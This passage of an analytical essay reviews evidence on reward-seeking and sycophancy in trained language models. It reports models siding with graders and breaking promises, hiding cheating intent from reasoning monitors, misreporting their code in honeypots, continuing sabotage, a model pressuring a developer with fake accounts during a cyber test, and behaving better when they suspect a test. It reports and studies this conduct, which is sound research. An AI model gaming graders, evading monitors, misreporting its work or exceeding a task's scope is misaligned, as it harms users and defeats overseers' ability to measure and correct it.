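A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' wishes must conflict, because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents only that EU law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers also tested their method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly indicated which party each version had been trained to please.

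They then tested checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints generally sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during the run. So the training had not just made the model more responsive to whatever the documents described.

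Another test concerned honesty. The model could complete a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. Before it was trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion hardly affected it. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. An optimist could take some comfort from this. But the model's honesty depended on its belief about the grader, so the result gives no assurance that honesty would carry over to situations where the model expects no grader, or expects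 one it can fool.

These were not the models that OpenAI released, and safety training might have weakened the tendency. The honesty result compares only two checkpoints, and the strength of the trend in coding style varied between evaluations. A run that focuses on capabilities also differs from preference training, so we can't infer from the experiment how far human ratings would have the same effect. The experiment also doesn't refute Turner's doubt that ordinary training makes reward a model's goal, because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its beliefs about the grader even if the model doesn't value reward for its own sake.

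Learning to cheat seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on the grader's preference. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring shifted towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this trend. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

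Suppose, for example, that a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 updates and divides them evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets up to 1,000 chances of reinforcement. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets up to 10. The habit of working out what the grader wants could help on every task, so it gets up to 10,000 chances either way. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that don't is roughly a straight line when the variety of tasks is plotted against the habit's starting frequency on logarithmic scales. Each time that frequency falls tenfold, the variety of tasks therefore has to grow by a roughly constant factor for training to still end in reward-seeking.

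Adding training cases in which honest answers score well and agreeable ones don't, the equivalent of moving the coin in the video game, should work against a fixed habit of agreeing with users, because that habit will sometimes score badly. It may not work against a model that tries to give whatever answer the grader will reward, because such a model can be honest in those cases and still agree with users wherever agreement scores well. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues warn that training on a wider range of tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

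Honesty could also be a general strategy. If honest answers scored well in every environment, training would favour a habit of honesty by the same arithmetic, and optimists would have a better argument than any based on the number of adjustable weights. But the scoring would have to be accurate nearly everywhere, because each environment that rewards a pleasing falsehood favours reward-seeking over honesty. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints with different amounts of training rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

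### Training and hidden reasoning

There is now some evidence for reach, though it is less reassuring than optimists hoped. Højmark and colleagues review Anthropic's studies of the internal activity of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward.

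Training evidently did reach and strengthen this hidden activity. Pope and Belrose expected gradient descent to dismantle secret plots, but the loss of reward shows that reasoning about the grader was useful, so there was no pressure for gradient descent to remove it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI lowered a model's reward when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. The penalty depended only on what the model wrote, so it selected for reasoning that did not mention cheating.

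### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a scoring change that reached the public is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and described it in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable. In conversations they posted online, it praised someone for stopping their medication and called an absurd business idea genius. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

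The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some conversations, but had no evidence that memory generally did so.

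A fairly small change in the weight of a reward can reverse the direction of selection. In an invented example, flattering answers score 0.2 lower than candid ones on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. Flattery has a net disadvantage of 0.06 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, and a net advantage of 0.08 if it has 60%. At an optimisation pressure of β = 10, the reweighting formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts that a model that flatters users 10% of the time before training will do so about 6% of the time afterwards in the first case and about 20% in the second. A signal can therefore suppress a trait without removing it, and the trait may return when developers add a new signal for other reasons.

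OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before release, and the small share of users who received the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

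The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether users liked a model that had been trained partly on what users liked. Any bias in the ratings would also have improved the test results. Users who press the thumbs-up button are also judging answers to their own questions, where Shapira and colleagues expected the bias to be strongest. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people even described flattering replies as objective.

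OpenAI responded late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let poor behaviour block a release even if A/B tests were favourable.

### Three readings of the episode

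Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange drives that nobody chose, and they have cited chatbots that feed users' delusions as an early sign. A chatbot can explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. In their view, this shows that the model understands what people want but pursues something else.

The gap between what the model can explain and what it does counts against optimists who expect good values to follow from understanding them. But a model could have this gap without an alien drive, simply by learning to say what gets a thumbs-up, because an explanation of how to treat psychosis and a warm reply to a deluded user can both please the person who asked. There would be more support for an alien drive if the model had flattered people in ways they disliked, or had tried to keep conversations going at the expense of its ratings.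 Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did either.

Optimists can reply that flattery is a human fault. If a model draws its character from human writing, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose, rewarding it for pleasing people would naturally bring out one of the many flatterers in that writing. Optimists can add that OpenAI corrected the fault within a week. But it did so mainly by replacing the flattering model with an older one, which is little evidence of whether further training could have fixed the model. The change to the system prompt is better evidence that the behaviour was easy to alter, since OpenAI thought it removed much of the harm. The correction also depended on people noticing the flattery, which they did because it was so blatant, and a shift a quarter as large might have stayed in place for months.

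The simplest reading is that the model did what the new mixture of rewards scored highly. This reading predicts the direction of the change and needs no assumption about the model's inner life. It is a better adaptationist explanation than most because a known change in scoring came just before the trait increased. In Yang and colleagues' small models, most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training. OpenAI, by contrast, started with a finished assistant, and a single update made it much more sycophantic. So selection can be the dominant cause of a particular change in a trait even if most of the trait's original strength came from elsewhere.

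However, OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. To measure the effect of users' ratings, it would have to repeat the update without them and compare the two models. Even a clear result would not show how the ratings changed the model. They could have strengthened a habit of agreeing, a flattering character or an interest in what users reward, and each would make the model behave differently when a user wanted criticism.

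### Improvement after developers targeted misconduct

The strongest evidence for optimists is that developers who set out to reduce a fault have often succeeded. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

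That improvement covered ordinary use as well as prepared tests, which supports both carry-over and the optimists' claim that changing the scoring changes the trait. But OpenAI supplied both the measure of sycophancy used in training and the one used to judge the result. If its graders miss subtle agreement, such as accepting a doubtful premise without comment, training could have made some of the sycophancy subtler instead of removing it. The commercial pressure to please users also persisted. When some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days of launching GPT-5.

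The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns misconduct by models working as agents. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives preliminary results from a benchmark of honeypots, tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average and almost never in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

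The improvement carried over poorly to an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader and a target that was hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 did much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored its solution to the test data. In some honeypot attempts, it had also misreported the numbers its code used, making its solution appear to do something different from what it did. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is confined to recognisable kinds of cheating. The research took only a couple of days, and a single ordinary task is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if training had selected against the forms of cheating that developers test for.

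The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) independently tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models had. However, when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

Progress has been uneven across releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on safeguards compared with Mythos 5. The company also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

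### An attack on real people

The most serious of these incidents began in July 2026, when UK AISI ran a routine test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

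In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were only simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

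The incident is a clear failure of carry-over. A model extensively trained in good conduct harmed strangers while pursuing an assigned task. The incident also shows that a model's belief that it is being tested does not always improve its behaviour, since here the model used that belief as an excuse. The mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did resembles the one that Yudkowsky and Soares see in chatbots that encourage delusions, and it too may have an ordinary explanation. If training had rewarded the model for capturing data in many simulated networks, treating everyone it met as part of the exercise would usually not have reduced its reward. The investigation does not establish that this is the cause, but developers could test the explanation by training a model on exercises in which some people are off limits and attacking them reduces its reward.

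Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' greater awareness of being tested.

### When a model suspects a test

That disagreement now affects nearly every encouraging result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

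One difficulty is that models often consider whether they are being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes a pre-release evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

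A model can consider whether it is being tested without harm if doing so doesn't change what it does. Anthropic has tried to detect when it does by examining models' internal activity during automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that investigators linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether, or how much, this awareness made those choices better or worse.

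peralice's experiment measured such an effect directly. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on one honeypot from 34% to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 did cheat less than its predecessor without the hint, but it was also far more responsive to the idea of being watched.

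The consequence for safety tests follows from a simple average. If *s* is the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, then

measured misconduct = *s* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of about 12%. A later version that suspects a test in 96% of runs could bring the measured rate down to about 8%, even if the 7% and 34% rates stayed the same. Testers who saw only the drop in the measured rate would think that training had worked.

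Misconduct in a test is easier to interpret than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning suggests that it took the situation for a simulation, a mistake Mythos 5 has made about real people. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model suspects a test. UK AISI cautions that it can't rule out that awareness of being tested affected its own findings on sabotage.

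Højmark and colleagues found that even tests for reward-seeking can give misleading results. When they stated the conflict between a grader and users openly in the prompt, two models appeared to put users first. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The other, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

This is one reason the researchers taught beliefs through documents instead of prompts, and they suggest using the same method to study other traits that test awareness obscures. To study sycophancy, for example, researchers could teach one copy of a chatbot that its graders reward agreement while users want to hear the truth, and teach another copy the reverse. They could then ask both about the same false beliefs, in conversations that look like ordinary use. If both copies corrected the user equally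 often, the model's honesty would not depend on what it thought its graders wanted.
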